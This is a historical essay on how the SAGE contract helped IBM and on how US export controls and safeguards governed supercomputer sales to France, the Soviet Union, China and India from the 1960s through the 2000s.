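In 1952 four MIT engineers, led by Jay Forrester, looked for a company to turn their experimental computer, Whirlwind, into something a factory could produce. They visited IBM, Raytheon and two divisions of Remington Rand, the maker of the UNIVAC. They spent an evening on Remington Rand's yacht with the company's new chairman, General Douglas MacArthur.

The engineers scored each company on a list of weighted criteria. Some were technical, but many concerned management and service: how quickly the company made decisions, how good its production and repair staff were, and how long the train took from MIT. IBM scored 1,816, Remington Rand 1,374 and Raytheon 1,067. Jacobs does not give the weights, so it is hard to say which criteria decided the result. Forrester later praised IBM's "purposefulness, integration and esprit de corps", and the links between its research,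 factory and maintenance staff. Remington Rand may have suffered by comparison because two of its divisions were candidates for the same job.

IBM started work under a subcontract in October 1952, but it still had to win the much larger order for production machines. Its president, Thomas Watson Jr., said he worked harder for that order than for any other sale in his life. According to History of Computer Communications' *Real-Time Computing*, he agreed to build a factory based on a handshake from Forrester. McMullen calls the choice of IBM almost a foregone conclusion because it was the leading computer company. By late 1953, its year of design work with MIT was probably an equally good reason to choose it.

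### What IBM took away

IBM says that SAGE brought in 80 percent of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. SAGE's share of its total revenue was much smaller, because IBM still earned most of its money from punched-card equipment and had only just begun to sell electronic computers. Noble's *IBM Research Center* gives a broader figure: Air Force contracts, including one for the B-52 bomber, produced over half of IBM's electronic data processing revenue during the 1950s. If SAGE was worth $500 million to IBM, and most of that arrived by 1958, it averaged about $70 million a year, while IBM's computer and punched-card divisions expected $700 million in 1958. The money mattered most early on, when IBM had few other customers for computers.

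The most valuable technology was magnetic-core memory, which Forrester had invented. It was far more reliable than the electrostatic tubes that earlier computers used for memory. Each bit was stored in a tiny ring, magnetized in one direction for 0 and the other for 1. Wires ran through a grid of these rings in rows and columns. To change one ring, the computer sent half the necessary current along its row and half along its column, so only the ring where the two wires crossed received enough to flip.

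IBM had its own electrostatic memory tube and at first wanted to use it in SAGE. The MIT and IBM teams settled such questions in person, and for months MIT engineers drove four and a half hours to IBM's plant in Poughkeepsie every week to argue about the design. In 1954 IBM was struggling to make its 702 business computer competitive, and memory was one of the main problems. That year it announced two new machines with core memory, the 704 and the 705.

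SAGE also gave IBM factories and experienced staff. About 300 employees worked on it full-time at the end of 1953, and more than 7,000 were involved by 1958. They learned to produce very large computers in series and keep them running day and night.

It is less clear how much IBM gained in real-time software, which responds to events as they happen. RAND and its offshoot, System Development Corporation, did most of the programming for SAGE, building on work at Lincoln Laboratory. But IBM learned what hardware such software needed, including screens, telephone links and a standby computer.

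IBM used what it learned from SAGE to build Sabre, a reservation system for American Airlines. Booking clerks had a problem a little like that of air defense operators. Clerks in many cities needed the same up-to-date records within seconds, and each sale had to show up at once for all the others, or two passengers might get the same seat. Perry Crawford, a friend of Forrester's who joined IBM in 1952, was the first person there to suggest using SAGE technology for airline reservations.

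### Did SAGE make IBM dominant?

The economist Kenneth Flamm and the historian Paul Edwards both argue that military money played a large part in the rise of American computing. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) cites Flamm on the large share of early computers that did government work. It concludes that government dominated electronic computing before 1960, as both funder and customer. On this view, companies like IBM could learn to build computers at public expense before there was much of a private market.

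Edwards focuses more on military command. According to Rozee's summary, he argues that computers forced the Air Force to rethink how officers should control a battle. This helped create demand for later command systems. Volmar (2018), in *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, counts nearly two dozen that the Air Force began in the late 1950s, most of them descended from SAGE. Edwards also estimates that one in eight of the world's programmers worked on SAGE in the mid-1950s. Many did not work for IBM, so their training helped its competitors too.

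IBM may have come to lead the computer industry even without SAGE. For decades it had leased punched-card machines to businesses, trained the operators and repaired the equipment, so it already knew the customers who would later want computers. In 1950, two years before the SAGE contract, it had also decided to build its first large electronic computer, the 701. The National Research Council similarly points out that companies that used federal research still had to pay for their own factories and sales networks.

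These explanations are hard to separate, because MIT chose IBM partly for strengths that would have helped it succeed without SAGE. Burroughs also had a major SAGE contract, for the equipment that sent radar data to the centers, and it never came close to dominating the industry. But the comparison is rough, because Burroughs had a much smaller share of the work than IBM and did not build the main computer.

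SAGE probably explains when IBM pulled ahead better than why it stayed ahead. Without the contract, IBM would still have had its salesmen and punched-card customers in 1954, but it would have been offering them the 702 while it looked for better computer memory.

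## How did the United States decide who could buy or use a supercomputer?

By the 1960s American companies were selling the fastest computers, and foreign governments without their own could try to buy them. The US government decided case by case which buyers to refuse. Officials compared the machine with the customer's stated purpose, and in the 1970s they began to attach conditions that let them check on it after delivery. They also weighed trade and diplomacy, which in several of the biggest cases mattered more than estimates of how much the computer would help a weapons program.

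### How officials judged a sale

According to the National Academies, Congress gave the government lasting power over exports in the Export Control Act of 1949, after extending a series of temporary wartime laws. A company that wanted to sell a fast computer abroad applied to the Commerce Department for a license. Commerce consulted the State and Defense Departments, and also the atomic energy agency if the machine might help someone design nuclear weapons. If the departments disagreed, the case could go to a board of the three departments' secretaries, or to the president.

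A sale to a communist country also needed approval from CoCom, the committee the United States and its allies used to coordinate their export controls. *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025) dates CoCom's controls on computers to 1958. A member government could request an exception for a one-time sale of a banned item for civilian use, and the United States could block the request by objecting.

CoCom did not restrict sales to its own members. When France, a member, wanted an American supercomputer for its nuclear weapons laboratory, the United States decided alone whether to allow the sale.

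### The directive against the French bomb

On April 20, 1964, McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, signed a top-secret directive on nuclear help to France. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964), or NSAM 294, stated that the United States opposed new nuclear forces unless they were assigned to NATO. Because France was building a force of its own, NSAM 294 directed agencies to withhold equipment, information and joint research that would help French warheads or missiles by "significantly affecting timing, quality or costs". Agencies also had to withhold anything that would mark the United States as a major supplier or collaborator.

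The first test required a forecast of how much later or worse the French weapons would be without the item. The second required no such forecast, because a computer that made no difference to the bomb could still embarrass the US government if people found out who had made the computer. The directive did not mention computers, and it warned agencies not to restrict ordinary cooperation unduly.

Secretary of State Dean Rusk had to apply it within months. Late in 1964, two French requests were waiting for a decision, one for 63 kilograms of uranium-235 and the other for two American computers. In *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant*, Rusk urged Bundy to approve the uranium quickly because the amount mattered little to the French program and a refusal would break a 1959 agreement between the two governments.

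No agreement covered the computers, so Rusk could have refused them with much less diplomatic damage. But he was not sure that blocking the sales would slow the French program enough to justify interfering in trade. He also wanted to know how closely the computers would associate the United States with the French bomb. He called the matter "complex and difficult" and made no recommendation.

In May 1965, Washington refused an export license for a computer sale to the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, which ran both civilian research and weapons design. The CEA had become interested in Control Data's 6000 series and a large IBM 360 after their makers announced them in 1964, according to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn 2013). In October 1966, the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that let the CEA's civilian side,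 but not its weapons division, buy advanced American computers. The civilian side got a Control Data 6600 in October 1967 and an IBM 360/91 the next year.

The compromise had an obvious weakness, because it relied on a French agency to keep its own weapons designers off its own computers. The embargo made one laboratory's work harder but did not cut France off from fast computing. By Mounier-Kuhn's count, France had 148 large computers by 1969, more than any country except the United States.

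Rusk's doubts look justified in hindsight. Using older American machines, the designers at Limeil found the idea for their hydrogen bomb in April 1967, six months before their civilian colleagues received the 6600.

### France tries to build its own

De Gaulle's government launched a national computer program, the Plan Calcul, in 1966, partly because of the refused license. The American company General Electric had bought control of Bull, France's leading computer maker, in 1964, and French officials worried about depending on American firms for ordinary business machines too.

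The plan created a company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), which aimed mainly at the middle of the market. Mounier-Kuhn describes its plans for a large scientific computer, the P4, as very vague. A smaller design became the Iris 80, which he ranks with the IBM 360/60, well below the machines the CEA had wanted. The Debré–Fowler compromise probably weakened the case for the P4, because it let civilian scientists buy American machines just as CII was getting started.

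The French government did not intend to run the computer industry itself, but according to *Plan Calcul* (2022), it became CII's funder, entrepreneur and customer, and the program shrank into a state arsenal for information technology. A European partnership with Siemens and Philips collapsed in 1975, and France merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, a company under American control. The Plan Calcul had failed to replace American supercomputers, and around the same time the French weapons division was trying to buy another one from Control Data.

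### The argument over a CDC 7600

In 1974 Henry Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told the French that he would look sympathetically on a request for a CDC 7600, the successor to the 6600. The Defense Department indicated that it saw no problem, and the French ordered one through Control Data's French affiliate.

In 1974, IBM had asked the government whether to pursue French interest in an IBM computer for the same weapons work, and officials had recommended that it drop the discussions. When IBM heard about its rival's order, its vice-chairman confronted the deputy secretary of state. IBM wanted the government to treat all American manufacturers equally.

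Control Data applied for its license in July 1975. Officials at State, Commerce and the agency then responsible for nuclear weapons research balked because Kissinger's encouragement had never become written policy, and the only written guidance they had, NSAM 294 and the Fowler–Debré letters, ruled out the sale.

In late summer, two of Kissinger's advisers, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, examined the question in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*. They first considered Fowler's 1966 argument that the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 could cover exporting computers to bomb designers. The treaty forbade its parties to encourage or take part in anyone's nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space or under water. They saw little basis for Fowler's reading, but agreed that NSAM 294 clearly prohibited the sale.

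They gave Kissinger three options:

- End the embargo on advanced computers for the French weapons program. This would be a major change of policy with no obvious rationale.
- Make a one-time exception for Control Data. State Department officials liked this because it would attract the least political attention, but IBM was certain to find out and protest.
- Approve one large computer and let France choose the American supplier.

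Lodal and Sonnenfeldt recommended the third option. They advised against demanding major concessions in return, such as a French signature on the test ban treaty or tighter controls on French nuclear exports, because they thought France would not agree to so much for one computer. Kissinger initialed his disapproval of their recommendation, and the memorandum gives no reason.

French officials kept asking about advanced computers. Jean-Laurens Delpech, the French armaments chief, raised the subject in October (Sonnenfeldt, 1975, *Memorandum for the Record by Helmut Sonnenfeldt, 'Conversation with Delpech'*), and another official asked about the 7600 by name in November (Wilson Center, 1975, *Memorandum of Conversation between Roger C. Molander and M. Conze*).

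By May 1976 Kissinger had come round to approving the sale. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*, he conceded that the computer would be particularly useful for designing French warheads and testing them underground, but argued that a refusal would achieve little. It would rebuff the French on a project they cared about greatly, and they might combine the less advanced American computers they already had. It might also reverse their recent moves toward military cooperation and underground testing. French nuclear forces would continue to develop anyway, though a refusal "may slow that process somewhat".

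That last admission is hard to reconcile with NSAM 294, which treated a significant effect on timing as a reason to refuse. Kissinger thought that good relations with France mattered more than the delay, but he did not argue that the effect was too small to count. He asked for an exception that would leave the 1964 policy formally unchanged. To satisfy IBM, the exception would also cover a comparable machine from another American supplier. This in effect combined his advisers' second and third options.

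Kissinger also hoped to get something in return for the computer. France was planning to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, which could separate plutonium for bombs. In March, the French foreign minister had seen no reason not to sign, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. Kissinger suggested that President Ford tell the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, about the computer only after satisfactory discussions during Giscard's state visit.

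Ford met Giscard on May 17, two days after Kissinger signed the memorandum. They discussed nuclear exports briefly and put off the details until the next day. Near the end of the meeting, Ford brought up the computer. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he told Giscard, "We have an internal problem with IBM that we must sort out ..." Ford did not say what the decision was and did not mark Kissinger's memorandum, but in context he can hardly have meant a refusal. The conversation does not establish that Control Data received a license or delivered the machine. If Ford did mean to approve the sale, he gave up whatever leverage it offered before the two sides had finished discussing nuclear exports.

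### Selling to the Soviet Union under safeguards

The United States had no agreed way to check how France, an ally, used a computer once it arrived, but American officials developed one for the Soviet Union. They used safeguards, which were conditions on an exported computer, such as inspections and usage logs, meant to stop military use. The historian Mario Daniels traces these safeguards in *Safeguarding Détente* (reprinted by the German exchange service DAAD, 2024).

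Soviet leaders decided in 1967 to import foreign computers as part of a plan to speed up production at home, according to a thesis by Cappiello. The CIA estimated that the Soviet Union made only 800 computers in 1970, while American companies made 16,000.

The first big case concerned the physics institute at Serpukhov, which had the world's largest proton accelerator. The Soviets were negotiating with the British company ICL for two of its 1906-A computers, but were more interested in a CDC 6600, which was about five times as fast. Officials in Washington feared that the institute's computer would be used for nuclear test calculations. In November 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission submitted the first list of possible safeguards to the president's science office.

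Officials disagreed about whether the safeguards would work. The United States refused to allow the sale of the CDC 6600 in the summer of 1970 and vetoed the sale of the British ICL machines in CoCom that November. Edward Heath, the British prime minister, then persuaded President Nixon to reopen the ICL case. The State Department favored a sale with safeguards, and the Defense Department opposed it. Nixon approved the sale in May 1971 on the condition that Britain enforce the safeguards.

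Kissinger turned this into general policy in March 1974 with another secret directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 247. It classified computers by their processing data rate, the number of bits they could handle in a second. (In the 1990s officials used a different measure, millions of theoretical operations per second.) Sales of computers faster than 8 million bits a second had previously faced special scrutiny and probable refusal, and the directive raised that threshold to 32 million. Buyers of machines above the threshold, and of some below it, had to accept safeguards in the sales contract. The largest Soviet computer, the BESM-6, processed 13 million bits a second. The IBM 370/158, which the Soviet travel agency Intourist and a giant truck factory on the Kama River wanted, processed 44 million.

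Daniels lists five main safeguards. Their limits, in the right-hand column, follow from how each one worked.

| Safeguard | What it could reveal or prevent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visits by Western specialists, monthly for the largest machines | A computer that someone had moved or enlarged, or work that plainly did not fit the contract | Work between visits that left no trace |
| Detailed records of all computations, which went to the US embassy for analysis | Long unexplained jobs and unfamiliar programs | Very short jobs, and military work that looked like approved work |
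| A less powerful machine than the buyer wanted | Large amounts of spare capacity | Military jobs small enough to fit |
| A limited stock of spare parts | Years of use after a breach, since parts often failed | Use until the parts ran out |
| Western staff living at the site, in exceptional cases | Open misuse at any hour | The real purpose of a calculation |

Critics worried about secret jobs as short as 100 milliseconds. Suppose someone slipped in one such job every minute for a 30-day month. The 43,200 jobs would take 72 minutes in total, or about a sixth of one percent of the computer's time, which would be easy to overlook in the totals. But simulating a bomb this way would be awkward, because the program would have to save its results and restart 43,200 times, and the saving and restarting might show up in the records.

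How well the logs worked also depended on the customer. A long physics simulation would have stood out on a computer used to book airline seats, but not on one at Serpukhov, because particle physicists and bomb designers both used Monte Carlo methods to follow particles through matter. An inspector there would have needed to understand the program and the numbers in it to tell weapons work from particle physics.

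The truck factory's computer could help the Soviet military even when used exactly as the contract allowed, and no inspection could have caught that. Armies need trucks, and the plant was to make 150,000 of them a year.

Computer companies supplied and paid the inspectors, who sent their reports to the companies' home government. This saved public money but meant that the people looking for violations worked for a firm that hoped to sell more to the same customer.

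The Soviet government accepted all this "without demur", in the words of a 1974 report in *Science* that Daniels quotes. This was remarkable because it did not let international nuclear inspectors into the country until 1986. It wanted the computers badly enough to give foreigners access to its institutes and factories. The US embassy in Moscow advised Washington that Soviet leaders would treat each license as a signal about US-Soviet relations as a whole, which made it almost impossible to decide on purely technical grounds.

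Companies found the process hard to predict. Officials avoided setting formal precedents and negotiated each large sale separately. William Norris, the head of Control Data, complained that the Defense Department's reviews of sales to Eastern Europe were "inconsistent" and were creating an adversarial relationship with industry, according to Phenomenal World (2021).

### China refuses the inspectors

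China at first faced stricter rules than the Soviet Union. The American delegation told CoCom in October 1968 that no computer on CoCom's control list should go to China, because computers could improve warheads and make missiles more accurate. In 1969 CoCom's members made 42 kinds of goods harder to sell to China than to the Soviet Union, a policy known as the "China differential". Japan's prime minister, Tanaka Kakuei, wanted to bring computers as gifts when he visited China in 1972, but could not get CoCom's approval. By March 1975 members had lifted the stricter rules on all 42 kinds of goods except computers.

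The 1974 directive made American policy more even-handed by applying the same computer rules to China and the Soviet Union. China still had trouble buying computers, because it would not accept inspectors. In February 1975 the American company Burroughs proposed to sell China a B-7700, which it said was no more powerful than computers already sold to the Soviet Union. The machine could do many kinds of work, from metallurgy to hydraulic engineering, so officials wanted strict safeguards on site. The board of secretaries rejected the sale in September. When Deng Xiaoping, then vice premier, complained that December, Kissinger replied that the United States would not sell a computer capable of ten million operations a second to either communist power.

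Gong contrasts this with the Cyber 172, an equally sophisticated Control Data machine. The company's French and Canadian subsidiaries had competed to sell it to China for oil exploration, and the French one won a $6.7 million contract in 1974. The French subsidiary still needed American permission, which it sought through its parent company in May 1975. Because the computer would only process seismic data, officials were more willing to bargain over how to monitor it.

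The Chinese trading company would not give a formal statement of who would use the machine and for what, so the State Department agreed to accept a letter with most of the same information. In March 1976 the Commerce Department asked for a condition restricting the computer to official use at the seismic data center for at least three years. The Chinese would not have accepted that, so Control Data offered to station an employee at the site for eighteen months under a technical service agreement, with the possibility of later visits. China agreed in principle, but did not give the technician unrestricted access to the computer. This arrangement put a Western observer at the site, but it was much weaker than the monthly inspections and computation records that the Soviet Union had accepted.

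The United States approved the sale in October 1976, after pressure from the French government and about a month after Mao's death. Senior American officials called it a gesture of support for the new Chinese leaders. Control Data delivered the computer in September 1979, about five years after signing the contract. It was far more powerful than any computer a capitalist company had previously sold to China. But Cray Research had started selling the much faster Cray-1 during those five years, so the delay may have protected the American lead more effectively than the technician did.

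Allies also used the procedure against one another. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to let IBM sell a 370/138 to a factory in Shenyang. Japan objected that the application should come from Tokyo, because the main parts came from outside the United States and IBM Japan had assembled the machine. West Germany, which had had similar disputes with IBM, took Japan's side. The dispute was about which country should apply to sell the computer, not about what the Chinese might do with it. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted its own, and CoCom approved it. The computer did not ship until March 1980.

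Gong argues that the controls weakened because the sellers competed with one another and also had to agree in CoCom. The Cyber 172 case supports this, since France had both a contract to protect and a seat on CoCom. But the Burroughs refusal in the same period shows that the United States could still block a sale when it thought a computer had too many possible uses and the buyer would not allow checks.

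### The Bucy Report

Even if safeguards showed what a foreign customer did with a computer, they could not show what its engineers learned from having it. This learning became the main concern of a Defense Department panel led by Fred Bucy, an executive at the electronics company Texas Instruments. The panel's February 1976 report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, argued that the government should focus on protecting the knowledge needed to design and manufacture advanced products.

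The panel ranked the ways a country could acquire such knowledge, and worried most about complete factories, joint ventures, and licenses that came with a lot of teaching. Selling a finished product usually gave away much less. A country that buys a computer has one computer, and the seller can withhold spare parts. If it instead buys a chip factory and the training to run it, it can make its own machines for years, and the seller can't take the training back. The panel concluded that end-use promises and safeguards did little to protect this kind of knowledge.

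The Soviet bloc's copying of IBM's 360 fits the argument fairly well. Its engineers used the design to make a family of computers called Ryad, but Daniels writes that they never caught up. They could study the design, but they lacked IBM's factories and its experience in running them.

The report ranked finished computers among the less dangerous exports. But a supercomputer came with manuals, software, training and years of contact with the maker's engineers, so critics of détente could argue that selling one also meant selling knowledge, even if every calculation on the machine was harmless. Daniels concludes that such criticism helped end all sales of high-performance computers to the Soviet Union in the late 1970s.

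The new focus on know-how changed what officials meant by protecting a lead. Cold War controls had long aimed to secure American lead time over the Soviet Union, according to a Phenomenal World (2023) review of a history by Daniels and John Krige. Denying the Soviets a fast machine protected that lead only until their engineers could build an equivalent, whereas withholding manufacturing skill could delay the equivalent. The new focus also made licensing harder, because officials can measure a computer's speed but have no comparable way to measure what a visiting engineer learns. In the Export Administration Act of 1979, Congress told the Defense Department to list militarily critical technologies, with an emphasis on design and manufacturing know-how.

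### Foreign scientists on American machines

In 1985 the National Science Foundation began to open supercomputer centers at American universities. A visiting scientist from Poland or the Soviet Union could in principle run a program at one without any computer leaving the country. Reagan administration officials wanted the centers to keep Soviet-bloc scientists off the machines. Universities resisted because they did not want to sort their students and visitors by nationality or police research that was not secret. The dispute continued into 1986.

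A presidential directive of September 1985, NSDD 189, gave the universities some support. It stated that the results of federally funded basic research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify any results it needed to control. But the directive covered the results of research, and did not clearly settle who could use a supercomputer.

In some ways a university center could control the use of a supercomputer more easily than an exporter could, because it ran the machine itself, kept records of every job, and could close a user's account the same day. But its staff would have had as much trouble as an inspector at Serpukhov in working out what a physics calculation was for. A ban by nationality avoided that problem by excluding everyone from the listed countries, including a Polish astronomer who only wanted to simulate stars.

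## Did the supercomputer controls work, and why were they loosened?

The controls on supercomputers seem to have worked fairly well during the Cold War. Few fast Western machines reached the Soviet Union in secret, and Soviet-built machines were slower. The controls worked much less well in the 1990s, when ordinary business computers became as fast as the machines that the US government wanted to keep out of weapons laboratories. Between 1991 and 2002 the government raised its speed limit almost a thousandfold, partly because it could no longer enforce the old limits and partly because computer companies pressed it to.

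### How the rules of the 1990s worked

In the early 1980s American officials still judged supercomputer sales one machine and one customer at a time, as they had with France and the Soviet Union. Then Japan began making supercomputers. Under a 1984 arrangement, the United States and Japan jointly controlled about ten of the fastest models by name. In *Building on the Basics*, a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) report that American manufacturers found the licensing decisions arbitrary and suspected Japan of being more lenient with its own companies.

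In 1991 the two governments replaced the names with a threshold, agreeing to treat any computer above 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) as a supercomputer. Engineers could calculate a machine's MTOPS from its hardware without running a program, mainly using the number of operations its processing units could do per second and the length of the numbers they handled. This made the measure easy to apply to any computer, but the calculation ignored software and took little account of how well the parts worked together.

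President Clinton announced a more elaborate system in October 1995, with four tiers of countries. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, describe the tiers as they stood in 1996:

| Tier | Countries | When a seller needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | Never |
| 2 | South America, South Korea, Southeast Asia, South Africa, parts of Central Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
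| 3 | China, India, Pakistan, the former Soviet Union, most of the Middle East | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons users, above 7,000 for anyone |
| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan, Syria | No sales allowed |

For sales to tier 3 countries, the seller decided whether a customer was military. A company that believed its Russian customer was a civilian could ship a 7,000 MTOPS computer without asking anyone. Congress ended this in November 1997. Under the new law, sellers had to give ten days' notice before shipping anything above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and needed a license if any of five agencies objected. The Commerce Department also had to check on the computer after delivery.

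### A limit that followed the market

The limits in this table applied to sales to China, Russia and India. Before 1996 they marked where the special rules for supercomputers began.

| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Ordinary machines on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | Some workstations passed 195 by early 1993 |
| Late 1993 | 1,500 | – |
| October 1995 | 2,000 for military users, 7,000 for others | Business servers, about 4,200 in 1995; a desktop, about 200 in 1997 |
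| July 1999 | 6,500 for military users, 12,300 for others | – |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian users | – |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | – |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | – |
| January 2002 | 190,000, still the limit in January 2006 | A 32-processor server, about 190,000 in 2002; new desktops, 6,000–12,000 in 2004 |

The Clinton administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS in 1993 but settled for 1,500. McLoughlin and Fergusson attribute the lower figure to Japanese objections. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, attributes it to lobbying by the government's own arms control agency.

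The 195 MTOPS limit went out of date quickly. When officials chose it, it was a little above the peak speed of the Cray-1, by then a fifteen-year-old design. Within two years the California company Silicon Graphics was building workstations that exceeded it, and one of its employees complained about the rule to Clinton when he visited the factory. Diamond's 1997 *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* put a desktop with a 200-megahertz Pentium chip at roughly 200 MTOPS, so the supercomputer rules would have covered an office PC if the limit had not changed.

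The government set the 2002 limit at about 190,000 MTOPS to match a single product, a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips. Each chip was rated at 6,500 MTOPS, so by simple addition a server with 14 of them would have passed the old limit of 85,000.

The limit stayed well above desktop speeds. In 1997 the civilian limit was 35 times the speed of Diamond's desktop, and in 2004 the limit was still 16 to 32 times the speed of a new desktop. But a particular military calculation did not need a faster computer each year just because faster ones were on sale. Gary Milhollin, who ran the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a think tank that opposed many of the sales, made this objection in the Wisconsin Academy Review's *Designing the Third World Bomb* (1990). He argued that if old computers were safe to sell because better ones existed, the United States might as well sell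 bomb designs from the 1950s. He was right that the older computers were still just as useful to a weapons designer, but by the mid-1990s a designer could get that much computing power from thousands of dealers, which was not true of bomb designs.

### When is a control justified?

Goodman and his co-authors proposed a test with three conditions, all of which had to hold:

- Some problems of great importance to national security need very fast computers, and slower ones can't solve them or can solve them only badly.
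- Countries of concern have the scientific and military ability to work on those problems.
- The computers have features that make it possible to control them.

They thought there was a strong case that all three had held during the Cold War. For the 1990s, they turned the test into a range of possible limits. The bottom of the range was the speed of the fastest machine that nobody could realistically control. The top was the speed needed for the least demanding important military use that required a faster machine than that. A limit below the range would be unenforceable, and a limit above it would let rivals buy machines for work that the government could still have obstructed.

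To find the lower bound, the study looked at how computers were sold. A dozen room-sized machines that the manufacturer installs and repairs are much easier to track than thousands of cabinets that dealers sell, owners resell after a few years, and customers can upgrade themselves. In March 1994 Silicon Graphics charged $128,000 for a two-processor version of its Power Challenge server and $1.2 million for one with 18 processors. A customer could buy the small version legally and add boards later without the company knowing. The study assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its launch, and estimated the speed of the fastest uncontrollable machines at 4,200 MTOPS in 1995, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997.

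One group of military uses, including radar image processing and the development of underwater sound sensors, began at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, which included detailed military weather forecasts, began at about 10,000. A limit of 7,000 would therefore protect nearly as much as a limit of 5,000, but the study predicted that even 7,000 would be out of date by 1997. The government set the limit at 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military users in tier 3. The 2,000 limit was less than half the speed considered controllable in the study, and it could work only if sellers knew who their customers were.

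A House committee later criticized the study for calling these machines uncontrollable without estimating what controlling them would cost, and for not assessing what foreign countries could do with them. Both criticisms are fair. The researchers had only about three months, and they acknowledged that a "tolerable" cost of control was partly a matter of judgment. They also reported that Silicon Graphics and Cray were confident they knew where nearly all their servers were. But neither company could be sure how many processors a customer had put in them, so the study's main point still holds.

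### Clusters of ordinary computers

Buyers could also connect separate computers into a cluster. A program divided the work among them, and they exchanged results over a network. In the mid-1990s every part of a cluster was an ordinary product, and the software to run it was free on the internet.

How well this worked depended on the problem. Suppose one workstation needs 160 hours for a calculation. If the work splits into 16 independent parts, 16 workstations can finish it in 10 hours. But if each also has to wait 30 hours for data from the others, the job takes 40 hours, and 16 machines are only four times as fast as one. The networks in clusters were typically 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside a supercomputer, so waiting could easily take up most of the time. Clusters did well when each machine could work alone for long periods, as in many Monte Carlo calculations, but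 badly at weather forecasting, where conditions at each place depend on conditions next to it. For this reason Goodman and his co-authors based their estimates on multiprocessor servers instead of clusters.

Processors were even harder to control than complete computers. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994) pointed out in *High-Performance Computing* that manufacturers made popular chips in quantities of 100,000 or more, and that tens or hundreds of them would fit in a suitcase. Building a useful machine from them still took a lot of skill. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the software for its parallel computers, and the hardware was close to useless without it. A country that could buy chips but not finished supercomputers therefore had to do a great deal of programming itself.

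This obstacle was shrinking by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputers Central to Nuke Test Ban's Failure* (1999) reported that the supercomputers at American weapons laboratories were by then essentially large collections of commercially available computers, and that the laboratories were rewriting their nuclear weapons programs to run on them. A follow-up to the Stanford study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), concluded that controls on hardware were still viable but "much weaker than in the past". It had become hard to find an extremely important use that a rival would probably pursue and that the United States could still set back severely by withholding computers.

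Within a few years, the Defense Science Board, Congress's audit office and a Washington think tank had all recommended dropping MTOPS, which could not sensibly rate a cluster. In December 2005 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which had succeeded CoCom, approved a new measure based on trillions of operations a second.

### Pressure from the computer industry

Technical change meant the limits had to rise eventually, but companies strongly influenced the timing. Clinton had campaigned on economic security in 1992, with significant support from California's high-technology firms. Johnston describes heavy lobbying before both the 1993 and 1995 changes. One business group claimed that American companies lost $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs because of the controls that remained after 1993.

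Sales to Russia and China were a small share of American exports of these machines. From January 1996 to March 1997, American companies exported about 1,100 machines above 2,000 MTOPS, worth more than $550 million. China bought 46 of them and Russia eight, for $36.5 million, or less than 7 percent of the total value. The industry had a better case against a limit when it reached the level of workstations and desktops, because it then affected products that companies sold by the thousand.

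The controls also depended on allies' cooperation. CoCom ended in March 1994, and its successor gave no member a veto over another's exports. The United States could still refuse a sale, but it had fewer ways to stop another country from making it.

The government's reasons for raising the limits were weakest on security. Congress's auditors found that the Clinton administration had based its decisions on which computers were available, without clearly saying which military uses it wanted to prevent. Some of the controls Congress added in 1997 also worked poorly. By January 2002, the backlog of inspections had reached about 700, including some for computers too slow to be controlled under the raised limits.

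### India builds its own

The case of India became the standard example for both sides. India's weather service already had a Cray, under strict safeguards, to forecast monsoons. In the late 1980s the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered another, and Cray built it for $10 million. *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach 1993) reports that American officials then argued for two years over how to stop India from using it to design nuclear weapons and missiles. India gave up in December 1992. The computer stayed at the factory in Wisconsin, where Cray used it to test spare parts because no other customer wanted it.

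By then India had developed its own supercomputer, the PARAM, for about the price of the Cray. It linked as many as 256 small, readily available processors. The latest version was supposedly 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had ordered, though still far behind Cray's best machines. A PARAM cost about $350,000, and its first 14 buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two research institutes in Russia.

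Milhollin said the fact that India had to build its own machine "vindicates our policy". He argued that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle. Other opponents of the sale said the delay had also held back India's secret nuclear weapons work. Lisa Kjaer of Cray replied that the government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. India now had a cheaper computer that it could use for anything, including nuclear research, and sell to anyone.

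Both sides were partly right. The refusal probably delayed India by about two years, since Cray had its machine ready around 1990 and the first PARAM to attract wide attention appeared in 1992. It also left India with a computer that was much harder to program. The comparison with the Cray almost certainly uses the PARAM's theoretical peak speed, and in 1995 India's computing center still had more than a hundred people writing software and adapting programs for its parallel machines. But the PARAM used Western processors, so the refusal had not kept American and British technology out of Indian supercomputers. The claim that India's weapons program lost time is much weaker. Johnston's source for it is an unnamed American official, and the claim assumes that weapons designers would have got time on a university computer and had no adequate alternative.

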